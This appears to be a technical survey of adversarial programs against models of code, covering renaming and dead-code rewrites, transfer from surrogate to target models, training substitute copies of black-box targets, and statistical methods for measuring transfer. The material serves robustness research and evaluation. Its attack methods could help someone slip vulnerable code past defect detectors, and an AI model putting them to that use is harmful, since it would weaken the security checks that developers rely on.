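# Transferability of adversarial programs between surrogate and target code models

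## Models of code, adversarial programs and surrogates

A model of code is a neural network that takes program text as input and classifies it, describes it, retrieves it or generates more of it. Programmers use such models to flag functions that may contain a vulnerability, find duplicated code and search large repositories. As with image classifiers, a small, carefully chosen change to the input can make these models give a wrong answer. For code, the change is usually a semantics-preserving rewrite, an edit that alters the program's text but not its behaviour, such as renaming a variable. An adversarial program is a rewrite of this kind, found by search, that turns a model's correct answer into a wrong one.

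The search always runs against a particular model, the surrogate. A rewritten program transfers if it also makes another model, the target, answer wrongly, even though the search did not use the target. (Many papers say "victim" for target.) Transfer is useful to attackers because the owner of a target may keep its weights secret. Because a search can take many model calls per program, evaluators may also want to build a set of adversarial programs once, against one well-known model, and reuse it on others. If few of those programs transfer, a new model will score well on the set whether or not it is robust.

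### One function in three versions

```c
/* original */
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer) { return buffer->offset == 0; }

/* variable renamed */
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *queue) { return queue->offset == 0; }

/* unused variable added */
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer) { int spare; return buffer->offset == 0; }
```

The original and its renamed version come from *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022). The version with the unused variable was added here as an illustration. A classifier built on the model CodeBERT classified the original correctly but misclassified the renamed version.

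All three return the same value for every input. A C compiler resolves a local variable to a place in memory or a register, so renaming it doesn't change what the program does, provided the new name replaces the old one everywhere and doesn't clash with another name in scope. Nothing reads `spare`, so the return value cannot depend on it. Renaming something that is also used outside the function, such as `buffer_empty` itself or the field `offset`, would break other code that refers to it. Yang and colleagues therefore rename only local variables.

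*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) shows how much a small edit can change a model's prediction. Given a Java method that sorts an array, a model called code2vec predicted the correct name, `sort`, with a probability of 98.54%. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction to `contains`, with a probability of 99.97%. Adding an unused declaration, `int upperhexdigits`, to the original method instead changed it to `escape`, with a probability of 100%. Yefet and colleagues had chosen both wrong names in advance, which makes these targeted attacks, whereas a non-targeted attack aims for any wrong prediction.

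Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) formally state the requirements for a successful attack in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*. For a classifier f, a program x with true label y and a rewritten program x′, they require that f(x′) ≠ f(x) = y, that x′ is syntactically valid, and that x′ does exactly what x does. Because f(x) must equal y, a program that the model misclassified before the rewrite cannot count as a success.

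Renaming and dead code (code that never runs, or whose result nothing uses) are the simplest rewrites, and Yefet and colleagues kept to them because a tool can apply both without analysing the program. Du and colleagues gathered a longer list from earlier attacks:

- adding a log statement, a try-catch block or a piece of dead code
- turning `while` loops into `for` loops and back
- exchanging two independent statements
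- reordering a binary condition
- exchanging `switch` and `if`
- flipping the value of a boolean variable and adjusting every use of it

Not all of these rewrites are as safe as renaming. An added log statement produces output that the original program didn't, and swapping the operands of `&&` can change behaviour if the first guards the second against an error. To judge a transfer claim, a reader needs to know which rewrites the tool applied and whether anyone compiled and ran the results.

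Some researchers also want the rewrite to look like something a person would write. An earlier attack, MHM, draws new names from a fixed list without regard to meaning, and has renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. In a user study by Yang and colleagues, participants rated the naturalness of MHM's programs at 2.18 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.95 for programs from Yang and colleagues' own method, ALERT.

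The search methods differ considerably. DAMP, by Yefet and colleagues, uses gradients. It holds the model's weights fixed, computes how the loss (the training measure of error) would respond to each possible name for a variable, substitutes the most promising name, checks the model's answer and repeats. ALERT uses only the model's outputs. A pretrained model, either CodeBERT or its relative GraphCodeBERT, first proposes names that fit the context, and ALERT keeps those whose embeddings (the vectors of numbers a network uses to represent its input) are closest to the original name's. It then replaces variables one at a time, starting with the most influential, and each time picks the name that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer. If this fails, a genetic algorithm tries combinations. The pretrained model therefore shapes the rewrites before the attacked classifier scores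 any of them.

### The models and where their weights come from

Older models of code learn a single task from random starting weights. code2vec breaks a function into paths through its syntax tree (the parse of the program into nested statements and expressions) and takes a weighted combination of them. A sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) model reads tokens in order with one network and writes its output word by word with another. Graph networks such as GGNN and GNN-FiLM treat the program as a graph and pass information along its edges, which link, for example, successive uses of a variable. Two such models share no weights, though they may share training data.

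Most of the later models start with pretraining, which trains a network on a large body of unlabelled code through tasks such as filling in hidden words. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller labelled dataset for one task, usually with a small new output layer on top. Almost all of these models are Transformers, networks in which each token's representation draws on other tokens through a mechanism called attention. In an encoder, every token can attend to every other, while in a decoder, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which suits generating text from left to right.

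| Model | Architecture | Pretraining data | Pretraining objective | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec, seq2seq, GGNN | syntax-tree paths; token sequence; graph | none | none (trained directly on the task) | random |
| CodeBERT | encoder, 12 layers | CodeSearchNet | masked tokens; replaced tokens | RoBERTa |
| GraphCodeBERT | encoder, 12 layers, with data flow as extra input | CodeSearchNet | masked tokens; data-flow edges; matching variables to tokens | CodeBERT |
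| UniXcoder | one 12-layer Transformer that can run as encoder, decoder or both | C4 web text, then CodeSearchNet | masked tokens; next token; masked spans; contrastive learning; comment generation | no earlier model named |
| CodeT5 | encoder-decoder, 12 + 12 layers | CodeSearchNet plus C and C# | masked spans; identifier tagging and recovery; code-comment generation | T5's architecture, new vocabulary |
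| CodeT5+ | encoder-decoder with separable parts | code alone, then code paired with text | masked spans; next token; matching text to code | random in small sizes; existing decoder-only models in large ones |
| Decoder-only large language models | decoder | code and general text, often undisclosed | next token | varies, often undisclosed |

CodeSearchNet, which appears several times in the table, is a collection of functions from public GitHub repositories in Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Go. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained CodeBERT on 2.1 million of these functions with documentation and 6.4 million without. The model has 125 million parameters and the same architecture as RoBERTa-base, an encoder for ordinary English. Its masked-token objective hides 15% of the tokens and trains the model to restore them. For the replaced-token objective, small language models replace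 some tokens with plausible alternatives, and CodeBERT learns to classify each token as original or replaced.

Starting from RoBERTa's weights improved CodeBERT's code search considerably. Feng and colleagues trained two versions of CodeBERT with the masked-token objective alone and scored them by mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct function in the results). The version that started from RoBERTa's weights reached 0.7549, while the version trained from scratch reached 0.6998, barely above RoBERTa itself at 0.6972.

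Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020) state in an appendix to *GraphCodeBERT* that they initialised the model with CodeBERT's released parameters, to speed up training, and trained it on the same dataset, so the two models are closely related in any transfer experiment. They added data flow, a graph whose nodes are the program's variables and whose edges record where each value comes from. In `v = max_value - min_value`, edges run from `max_value` and `min_value` to `v`. Two new objectives train the model to predict hidden edges and to match each node to its token in the code. Renaming variables can still affect the model because their names enter the network as tokens, even though a consistent renaming leaves every edge in place. In the paper's code-search results, the version without data flow has the same scores as CodeBERT to the third decimal in all six languages, so that version may simply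 have been CodeBERT.

UniXcoder is more loosely related to CodeBERT. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2022) describe it as a single set of weights that works as encoder, decoder or both, depending on a prefix and on a mask that sets which tokens can attend to which. They pretrained it on web text and then on code, and name no earlier model as its starting point. But its training data and its team both overlap heavily with CodeBERT's.

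Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CodeT5*, adapted T5, an encoder-decoder for ordinary text, and trained it to recognise which tokens are identifiers (names of variables and functions) and to recover them when masked. This training objective is relevant here because most attacks rename identifiers. *CodeT5-RNN* (2026) reports that CodeT5 was pretrained on 8.35 million code snippets. Its successor, CodeT5+, is a family of models whose parts users can combine or use separately. *CodeT5+* (2023) describes using the encoder alone to produce embeddings for a yes-or-no classifier.

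Decoder-only models learn to predict the next token. CodeGPT, an early example, was trained on CodeSearchNet, like the encoders above. Most of today's large language models are of this type, with far more data and parameters. They can also do a task from a written instruction without fine-tuning, in which case a test covers both the model and the wording of the prompt.

Models also differ in their tokenizers, which split program text into units from a fixed vocabulary and break rare words into pieces. In an example from Yang and colleagues, `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`. UniXcoder has a vocabulary of about 50,000 pieces learned from code, and CodeT5 has one of 32,000. According to the *CodeT5 Poster*, T5's default tokenizer maps even curly braces to an "unknown" symbol, and CodeT5's code-specific tokenizer shortens tokenized programs by 30 to 45%. The same renaming can therefore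 change one piece for one model and five for another.

Input length limits also matter, because models don't process tokens past the limit. CodeT5 was pretrained on at most 512 source tokens per input, according to *Dr. Boot* (2025), while the GraphCodeBERT team truncated code to 256 tokens for code search. Dead code near the end of a long function may therefore change one model's prediction but be cut from another's input.

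A model's name does not always identify it. *PTM4Tag+* (2024) points out that Hugging Face released its own "CodeBERT" with six layers and 84 million parameters, trained on the same data as the 12-layer original. Fine-tuning adds further variation, so reproducing a transfer result requires knowing the exact checkpoint, the fine-tuning data and the settings.

### The tasks

Defect detection (or vulnerability detection) takes one function and predicts whether it has a defect. Clone detection takes two functions and predicts whether they do the same thing; an attacker can rewrite one and leave the other unchanged. Both tasks have only two labels, so two models that are wrong on the same input must give the same answer, and their agreement adds no information beyond the fact that both are wrong.

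Authorship attribution and function naming are tasks with many labels. In authorship attribution, the model predicts which of a fixed group of programmers wrote a file. In function naming, code2vec's task, the model predicts a method's name from its body. In both tasks, it is less clear that the right answer stays the same whenever the program's behaviour does. Variable names are fair evidence of what a programmer meant and who the programmer was, and renaming them removes some of that evidence for human readers as well.

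Code search ranks a collection of functions by relevance to a query in English. GraphCodeBERT embeds the query and the code separately and ranks functions by the inner product of their vectors. Rewriting a function can move it up or down the ranking instead of flipping a label, so the experimenter has to decide how large a move counts as a successful attack. Tasks that generate text also need a threshold. For code summarization, Du and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the summary's BLEU score, which measures overlap in wording with the reference summary, fell to zero.

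How easily an attack succeeds depends heavily on the task, even before any transfer. The attack success rate is the share of programs a model first answered correctly that it answers wrongly after the rewrite. Running ALERT directly on each model, Yang and colleagues measured these rates:

| Task | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability prediction | 53.62% | 76.95% |
| Clone detection | 27.79% | 7.96% |
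| Authorship attribution | 35.78% | 61.47% |

GraphCodeBERT is the easier model to attack on two tasks but much the harder one on clone detection. Any claim that one model is more robust should therefore specify the task, as should any reported transfer rate.

### Access to the target

Attacks differ in what the attacker can see of the target. An attacker with the full weights (white-box access) can compute gradients and run DAMP on the target itself. An attacker with access to scores sees the predicted label and the model's confidence in it. ALERT and MHM need these scores because a drop in confidence shows that a renaming has brought the attack closer to success. An attacker who sees only labels can't distinguish a renaming that almost worked from one that did nothing. Searches that repeatedly query the target for scores or labels are called query-based attacks.

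An attacker with no access to the target must rely on transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), a study of image classifiers, defines this setting strictly, giving the attacker full access to the surrogate but allowing no queries to the target while generating the examples. Even then, the attacker usually knows the task, and often also the public dataset on which the owner fine-tuned the target.

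### Where a surrogate comes from

An attacker who can query the target but cannot see inside it can also train a copy. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues developed this approach for image classifiers in papers from 2016 and 2017. Yefet and colleagues, whose own method needs gradients, point to imitating the target as a realistic way around that requirement.

1. Collect a modest set of inputs of the kind the target handles.
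2. Send them to the target and record its answers.
3. Train a substitute model with those answers as the labels.
4. Use the substitute's gradients to create new inputs in the directions where its answer changes fastest, have the target label them, and retrain. Repeat for a few rounds.
5. Search for adversarial examples on the substitute, and try them on the target.

The fourth step needs adapting for code, because a small change along a gradient produces a new image but not a new program. The new inputs would have to come from valid edits, such as renaming identifiers.

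The final search in this procedure doesn't query the target, but the surrogate was trained on the target's answers. That training may take many queries even if the attack needs few afterwards, so a report that leaves them out understates the total. If adversarial programs transfer from such a surrogate, it has learned to imitate the target, including its mistakes. This is little evidence about whether two models trained separately would share a weakness.

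Using an independently trained model tests that more directly. For example, the experimenter fine-tunes CodeBERT and CodeT5 on the same labelled dataset, searches for adversarial programs on one and tries them on the other. The models are only partly independent, since they share the dataset and much of the pretraining corpus. Some pairs, such as CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, also share an ancestor. Experiments are needed to measure how much each of these shared factors adds to transfer.

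Using a bare pretrained encoder as the surrogate requires even less of the attacker. The encoder has no downstream task and outputs no labels, so the attacker searches for a rewrite that moves the program's embedding as far as possible from the original, hoping that any classifier built on that encoder will misclassify the result. Such classifiers are common. *CodeT5-RNN*, for instance, uses CodeT5's encoder, without the decoder, as the front end of a larger system. An attacker who guesses the right encoder has part of the target's initial weights.

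The last option is to use several surrogates at once. Yanpei Liu and colleagues showed in 2016, again on images, that an example optimised to fool an ensemble of models transfers better than one optimised on a single model. The gain was clearest for targeted attacks, where examples from a single surrogate almost never produced the chosen wrong label on another model. The reasoning is that a change that works on several different networks is less likely to exploit a quirk of any one of them. This depends on the networks being different, and related models such as CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT provide less variety than two unrelated models would.

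## Designing the test and counting transfers

Researchers use the word "transfer" for three different findings about adversarial programs, and each takes its own experiment to establish.

So far, "transfer" has meant cross-model transfer, from a surrogate to a target. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks on deep learning, ranks three cases of it by difficulty. Transfer is easiest between networks with the same architecture trained on different data, harder between different architectures trained for the same task, and hardest between networks trained for different tasks.

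A perturbation can also transfer between programs on the same model. Yefet and colleagues found that dead code inserted to fool the model in one program occasionally had the same effect in another, but their adversarial examples generally didn't transfer between programs. They also looked for transfer between models, for example from GNN-FiLM to GGNN, and found no significant evidence of it.

Finally, Jha and Reddy (2023), in *CodeAttack*, use "transferability" to mean that an attack method works on many models or tasks when run afresh on each. They evaluate their method on code translation, repair and summarization. CodeAttack queries the model it is attacking for output probabilities, about 37 times per program for a CodeT5 model that translates code. Its 89.3% success rate on that model is not evidence that a program found by attacking CodeT5 would also fool CodeBERT.

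Measuring cross-model transfer takes these steps:

1. Fix the task, the labels and the rule for scoring an answer.
2. Run both models on the original programs and keep those that both answer correctly.
3. Search for adversarial programs on the surrogate only, with limits on edits and model calls set in advance.
4. Compile the rewrites, run tests on them, and reject any that behave differently from the original.
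5. Freeze the set, along with a matched random rewrite of each program.
6. Run the adversarial set once on the target.
7. Run the matched random control on the target.
8. Report each rate with its counts and an interval.

### Choosing the task and the programs

The surrogate and the target should do the same task. Li and Tang (2025), in *A Small Leak Sinks All*, built adversarial programs with HABITAT, a search that inserts dead code, comments and empty print statements. They ran it on classifiers that identify a program's author or detect defects. To test large language models, they showed each model the original and rewritten programs and asked whether the two were functionally equivalent. Wrongly answering "no" is a different error from naming the wrong author or missing a defect, so the resulting rate does not measure transfer of the original error.

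Code search has no label to flip, so *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) counts a transfer when a rewrite raises the similarity between a query and a piece of code on another model. It reports that this happens in over 95% of cases. A small rise may leave the search results in the same order, so this figure isn't comparable with a rate of changed labels.

If the test includes only programs that both models answered correctly before the attack, existing errors don't count as transfers. Awad and colleagues measured transfer by the target's accuracy on adversarial versions of 2,000 sampled images. An image that the target would have misclassified without the attack lowers that accuracy just as a successful attack does.

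Counting images that the target already misclassifies can have a large effect on the measured transfer rate. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counts every adversarial image that the target gets wrong. On an ordinary network, the attacks I-FGSM and RAP score 36.5% and 87.8%. On a network trained to resist attacks, they score 39.7% and 42.9%. These last two scores are probably close because the second network misclassifies more than a third of the images before any attack.

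The filter can also leave very different sets of programs for different targets. In *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) started with 1,000 Python functions that a small seq2seq model named correctly. GPT-4 named 670 of them correctly, and CodeLlama only 90. Comparing their attack success rates therefore mixes differences between the models with differences between the programs. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoid this in their work on images by keeping only inputs that every system being compared answers correctly.

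### Keeping the target out of the search

In a strict transfer test, the search does not query the target, but the clean run still requires the target's answers on the original programs. To keep these answers out of the search, an experimenter can attack every program the surrogate answers correctly, then count transfers only among those the target also answered correctly in the clean run.

As Li and Tang describe it, HABITAT's search uses feedback from the target model, although they state that it has "no dependency on target model feedback". HABITAT chooses edits with a bandit, a procedure that tries several options, records a reward for each and gradually favours the best. The reward depends on how far the edit moves the program's embedding and whether the attack succeeded. Li and Tang define success by the target's classifier, so the reward depends on the target's output. The search also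 stops when the attack succeeds, so it must check the target after each attempt. Before combining experience from several models, Li and Tang measure the attack success rate for each pair of source and target models, and use those rates to guide the search.

These choices are reasonable for a query-based attack, but they mean that the success rates on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder are for programs found using the target. The later test on large language models is cleaner in this respect because the search didn't use those models.

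Tuning the attack on target results also leaks information from the target. Li and Tang tried eight settings for how closely the search follows past rewards. On defect detection, CodeBERT's attack success rate ranged from 10.46% to 14.64%, with an average of 12.45%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 239 programs, so the difference between the lowest and highest rates would be only ten programs. Reporting only the best setting would add about two percentage points to the average, which could easily be due to chance. The same problem arises when an experimenter tries several surrogates and reports only the one that transferred best, or sends several rewrites of each program to the target and counts a success if any of them works.

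The search therefore needs a stopping rule that uses only the surrogate. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (2024) describes a rule in which the attack continues for a fixed number of iterations after its first success, then selects the successful rewrites with the highest loss on the surrogate. If the settings need tuning against a second model, the final test should not use that model.

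A target can also influence the rewrites without being queried. Like ALERT, CodeAttack uses a pretrained CodeBERT to propose replacements. If the target is a fine-tuned CodeBERT, its starting weights affected which edits were chosen. The test can still be useful, but the report should mention the overlap.

### Checking that behaviour is unchanged

Many datasets contain single functions, which often won't compile without the rest of their project. The experimenter should put the rewritten function back into the project, build it and run the tests. For renamed local variables in C, a faster check is to compile both versions without debugging information and compare the machine code, which should normally be identical. For other edits, the experimenter should run the original and the rewrite on the same inputs and check that the outputs match.

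Several published attacks need such a check. One of HABITAT's edits inserts `print("")`, which prints a blank line. Jha and Reddy allow a substitute to have one more or one fewer operator (including brackets and arithmetic signs) than the original. Such an edit may stop the program from compiling or change what it computes. The attack that Zhang and colleagues reuse can rename function parameters and object fields. In Python, renaming a parameter breaks any caller that passes the argument by name.

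Zhang and colleagues also gave the language models Python code without its indentation, because the seq2seq surrogate reads code in that form. The Python interpreter cannot run such code. It is safer to edit the source file, test it, and only then convert it to the form each model needs.

Passing tests doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent, since tests cover only some inputs. Rewrites that fail the tests should count as unsuccessful attacks, and their programs should stay in the overall denominator. Dropping those programs would make an attack that often breaks code look more effective than it is.

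### The rates

The result depends on which rate is used. In an invented example, both models give the correct answer for 700 programs. The search runs on all of them and fools the surrogate on 350. For each of the other 350, the frozen set contains the best failed attempt.

| Group | Programs | Target fails on adversarial rewrite | Target fails on random rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite fooled the surrogate | 350 | 140 (40%) | 49 (14%) |
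| Rewrite did not fool the surrogate | 350 | 35 (10%) | 21 (6%) |
| All | 700 | 175 (25%) | 70 (10%) |

For a program x with correct answer y, let s(x) be the surrogate's answer and t(x) the target's. Let x′ be the adversarial rewrite of x and r the random rewrite. B is the set of programs that both models answer correctly, so s(x) = t(x) = y. A is the subset of B for which the surrogate answers the adversarial rewrite incorrectly, so s(x′) ≠ y. N( ) is the number of programs in a set.

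| Rate | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's attack success rate on B | N(A) / N(B) | 350 / 700 = 50% |
| Overall transfer rate | N(x in B with t(x′) ≠ y) / N(B) | 175 / 700 = 25% |
| Conditional transfer rate | N(x in A with t(x′) ≠ y) / N(A) | 140 / 350 = 40% |
| Control rate | N(x in A with t(r) ≠ y) / N(A) | 49 / 350 = 14% |
| Excess | conditional rate − control rate | 26 points |

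The overall rate averages the rate for programs that fooled the surrogate and the rate for those that didn't, weighted by each group's share of the programs: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. If a stronger search fooled the surrogate on 90% of programs and the two group rates stayed the same, the overall rate would rise to 37%. Readers therefore can't tell from the overall rate alone whether a gain came from a stronger search or from better transfer.

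The conditional rate is more relevant to an attacker who can choose among many programs, because the attacker can discard rewrites that failed on the surrogate. The overall rate is a better guide for an attacker who needs one particular vulnerable function to pass. Zhang and colleagues report 21.04% for GPT-4, which is an overall rate because its denominator includes rewrites that failed on the surrogate.

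Tuning an attack only for success on the surrogate may make it transfer worse. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) suggests that image attacks that fool their own network more often transfer less well. Figures from Wang, Ge and colleagues fit this pattern. The one-step attack FGSM fools its surrogate on 49.2% of images and another network, VGG-16, on 54.6%. I-FGSM, which takes ten smaller steps, fools the surrogate on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%.

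Some targets are also easier to fool than others, whatever the attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the transfer rate by the success rate of the same attack run directly on the target. If the direct attack fooled the example's target on 80% of the 700 programs, the normalized rate would be 25 / 80, or about 31%.

A low transfer rate doesn't show that the target is robust. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that a defended model can resist transferred examples simply because its weaknesses differ from the surrogate's. In the paper's results, the image defence PixelDefend, which kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation, fell below 10% under a stronger attack.

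With several targets, an experimenter who wants a single score must decide how to combine the results. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) tests image attacks on 18 networks and scores them by success against the networks' averaged output, by the number of networks fooled, and by whether an example fools all 18. The ILA attack ranks first by the number of networks fooled but third from last against the averaged output. Reporting the results in a table with one row per target avoids the need to combine them.

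### The matched random control

Any edit to a program can change a model's answer, so an experimenter needs a control to separate the effect of the search from the effect of editing the program. In the example, random rewrites broke the target on 14% of the programs in A, so only 26 of the 40 percentage points can be attributed to the search.

The control has to use the same programs that fooled the surrogate, because the search selects fragile ones. It succeeds most easily where the surrogate scored the correct answer only slightly above a wrong one, which may happen when a function is unusual, when its label is doubtful, or when the evidence for the label lies in a few variable names. These programs are often difficult for the target too, so a smaller disturbance of any kind will change its answer. This is why random rewrites make the target fail on 14% of the programs that fooled the surrogate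 but only 6% of the others. Subtracting the 10% control rate for all 700 programs from the 40% conditional rate would give an excess of 30 points and overstate the effect of the search.

Larger edits make models more likely to fail whether or not they share a weakness. In image research, Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that the usual limit on pixel changes is high enough to damage the content of the image, so their main test uses a quarter of that limit. Edits to code can also be very large. When Li and Tang raised the number of insertion points from 1 to 15 in an attack on CodeT5's authorship classifier, the success rate rose from 24.51% to 57.84%, but the amount of changed code also rose from 7.9% to 104.7% of the program's tokens.

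A matched control uses the same kind and number of edits as the attack and inserts text of similar length. Length should be measured in the target model's tokens, because a longer insertion can push the end of a function past the input limit. The report should also say what the experimenter randomized. If the control gives random names to the variables that the attack renamed, it tests whether the attack's choice of names matters. If it also picks the variables at random, it tests the choice of variables and names together.

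The control should also get the same number of attempts as the attack. Some attacks with "random" in their name are searches. WIR-Random, one of the attacks that Du and colleagues compared, draws new names at random but uses the model's scores to decide which variables to replace first, and it can try 30 candidates. Their StyleTransfer attack generates up to 500 randomly transformed versions of a program. If each random rewrite had an independent 2% chance of fooling the target, 30 attempts would succeed about 45% of the time. A control for a single frozen rewrite should therefore get one attempt. Extra random draws can make the control rate more precise, but the experimenter should average them rather than keep the best. HABITAT's random-only baseline measures the value of its learned choices, not how fragile the target is to one random edit.

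A stricter control is to insert the adversarial names found for one program into another. If they work nearly as well there as names found for that program, they disturb the target model wherever they appear, and fitting them to a particular program added little.

### Intervals and paired tests

A rate measured on 350 programs is fairly imprecise. The 95% interval is about 35% to 45% for the 40% conditional rate and 11% to 18% for the 14% control. Intervals are much wider with fewer programs. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, CodeLlama's 53.33% corresponds to 48 of 90 programs, which gives an interval of about 43% to 63%.

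The adversarial and random rewrites come from the same programs, so the comparison should be paired. McNemar's test does this by using only the programs on which the two rewrites had different effects. Suppose that, of the 350 programs in A, the target fails on both rewrites for 30, only on the adversarial rewrite for 110, only on the random rewrite for 19, and on neither for 191. These counts match the totals of 140 adversarial and 49 random failures. The test statistic is (110 − 19)² / (110 + 19), or about 64, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The paired 95% interval for the excess is about 20 to 32 percentage points. Readers can't calculate either result from the two percentages alone, so papers should publish the four counts or the answers for each program.

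With several rewrites or random draws per program, the bootstrap is easier to use:

1. Draw 700 programs from the 700, with replacement, keeping all the rewrites and answers for a program together.
2. Recalculate every rate, including its denominator.
3. Repeat about 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling should draw whole functions with all their rewrites, because ten rewrites of one function provide much less information than one rewrite each of ten functions. In clone detection, one function may appear in many pairs, so pairs that share a function should stay together. Functions from the same project may also need to stay together.

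These intervals reflect uncertainty from the sampling of programs, but not the variation between fine-tuning runs of the same model. To make a claim about CodeBERT and CodeT5 in general, an experimenter has to fine-tune each model several times and report how much the transfer rates differ between runs.

### Whether the models make the same mistake

On tasks with many labels, the target may predict the same wrong label as the surrogate or a different wrong label. The same-wrong-label rate is the share of A for which t(x′) = s(x′). If the two labels matched on 56 of the 350 programs in the example, the rate would be 16%, and the models would agree on 40% of the 140 transfers.

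The surrogate and target can give the same wrong label by chance, because some labels are common errors. A function-naming model may often predict `get` when it is wrong, for instance. To get a baseline for this chance agreement, the experimenter can shuffle the surrogate's wrong labels among the programs and count how often they still match the target's. On two-label tasks such as defect detection, each program has only one possible wrong label, so the same-wrong-label rate always equals the conditional rate.

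A targeted attack that transfers is stronger evidence of a shared weakness, because general damage to an input is unlikely to produce one particular label. Such transfer is also rare. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that most targeted attacks on images almost never transferred under their smaller limit on pixel changes.

### Weak targets and unusable answers

A transfer rate means little if the target model can barely do the task. In Li and Tang's defect-detection experiment, where random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, clean accuracy was 57.54% for CodeBERT, 58.97% for CodeT5 and 44.14% for UniXcoder.

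Suppose a target model has learned nothing about defects, and its answer after any edit is effectively random. It will classify about half the original programs correctly by luck, then get about half of those wrong after a rewrite. The attack success rate will be about 50%, even if the surrogate and target share no weakness. A model that always answers "no defect" may have similar accuracy, but no rewrite can change its answer, so its rate is 0%. Testing only programs that the target originally classified correctly doesn't solve this, since many of the correct answers are lucky. The random control would reveal the problem in the first model, because the control's success rate would also be close to 50%.

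Generative models can also fail to give an answer the scoring program can use. Zhang and colleagues asked for a one-word function name, but CodeLlama tended to write long explanations. Even though they counted any answer containing the right word as correct, its clean accuracy was only 9%, and they warn readers to treat its results with caution. If a rewrite makes a model give longer answers, a scoring rule can record an error even when the answer describes the code correctly.

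Refusals to answer can distort the rate in the other direction. When Zhang and colleagues allowed models to answer "I don't know", GPT-3.5's attack success rate fell from 29.49% to 6.43%. But it abstained on 83.20% of the rewritten programs, so it answered only about 10% correctly. Reports should give separate counts for correct, wrong, abstaining and unusable answers, for both the original and the rewritten programs.

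The prompt must stay the same between the two runs, including any examples or list of permitted answers. Zhang and colleagues observed some randomness in the models' output even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise it. Running the original programs twice shows how often an answer changes without an edit.

### Checklist for reading a published rate

- Did the experimenter search on one model and test the same rewritten programs on another?
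- Were both models doing the same task?
- Does the denominator include all programs, those both models first answered correctly, or only those whose rewrites fooled the surrogate?
- How accurate was the target on the original programs, and how many remained after filtering?
- Did target results affect the rewards, the stopping rule, the settings or the choice of surrogate?
- Did anyone compile the rewrites and run tests on them?
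- How often did one random rewrite of similar size fool the target on the same programs?
- How did the scoring treat abstentions and unusable answers?
- Does the paper give counts and an interval that treats each program as one unit?

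## Transfer among CodeBERT, CodeT5 and other fine-tuned models

Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that DAMP's adversarial programs transfer from GNN-FiLM to GGNN, two graph networks trained on the same data. They left the question open.

Both networks do a task called variable misuse, in which the model picks which of the available variables belongs in a gap in a program. In one C# example, GGNN correctly filled a gap in a method called `Equals` with the field `DestinationType`. Renaming `destination`, a local variable in a different method, to `scsqbhj` made GGNN pick `SourceType` instead. The two fields have the same type, so the wrong choice still compiles and introduces a bug.

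Names like `scsqbhj` may help explain the negative result. DAMP picks a name by following the gradient of one network's loss, and `scsqbhj` probably works because of the vector GGNN happened to learn for it. GNN-FiLM learns its own vectors, so the same name could have little effect on it.

Yefet and colleagues assume that an attacker using DAMP can compute gradients on the target or on a similar model. GNN-FiLM and GGNN are both graph networks trained on the same data, but they were not similar enough for clear transfer. A surrogate trained to imitate the target's answers might do better. *Vulnerable Code Search* reports that DAMP's rewrites transfer between models for another task, code search, though it measures only shifts in similarity scores.

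### Five models that write comments

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation*, tested transfer across every pairing of five models that write a short comment describing a function. Three are sequence-to-sequence models, built respectively on an LSTM (a network that reads tokens in order), a Transformer and a graph neural network (GNN). The fourth, CSCG, learns to write comments and code together. The fifth, Rencos, retrieves similar functions to help it write the comment. All five share training data, but none is fine-tuned from a pretrained model such as CodeBERT, so they have no starting weights in common.

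Their attack, ACCENT, renames at most two or three identifiers per function:

1. For each identifier, it draws a set of candidate names and finds the one that most harms the surrogate's output.
2. It measures how closely each identifier relates to the whole function, by comparing their vectors. A separate LSTM, trained on the same datasets, supplies the function's vector.
3. It combines the two measures, ranks the identifiers and renames the top ones everywhere they occur.

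In one example, ACCENT renamed the method `bytes` to `toBytes` and the variable `output` to `rawOutput`. The model's comment changed from "get response as byte array" to "get explicitly number of bytes from byte array". Zhou and colleagues report that all of ACCENT's rewrites compile, but renaming a public method would break code elsewhere that calls it.

They measured transfer by the fall in average BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference comment. The table below shows that fall as a percentage of each model's original score, calculated from their Java results with at most two renamed identifiers. Each row is the model ACCENT searched on, and each column is the model tested on the renamed functions.

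| Surrogate | LSTM | Transformer | GNN | CSCG | Rencos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 63% (direct) | 57% | 59% | 66% | 1% |
| Transformer | 55% | 70% (direct) | 60% | 66% | 1% |
| GNN | 49% | 52% | 58% (direct) | 62% | 1% |
| CSCG | 55% | 57% | 61% | 79% (direct) | 2% |
| Rencos | 43% | 46% | 56% | 56% | 8% (direct) |
| Random renaming | 31% | 39% | not tested | 44% | not tested |

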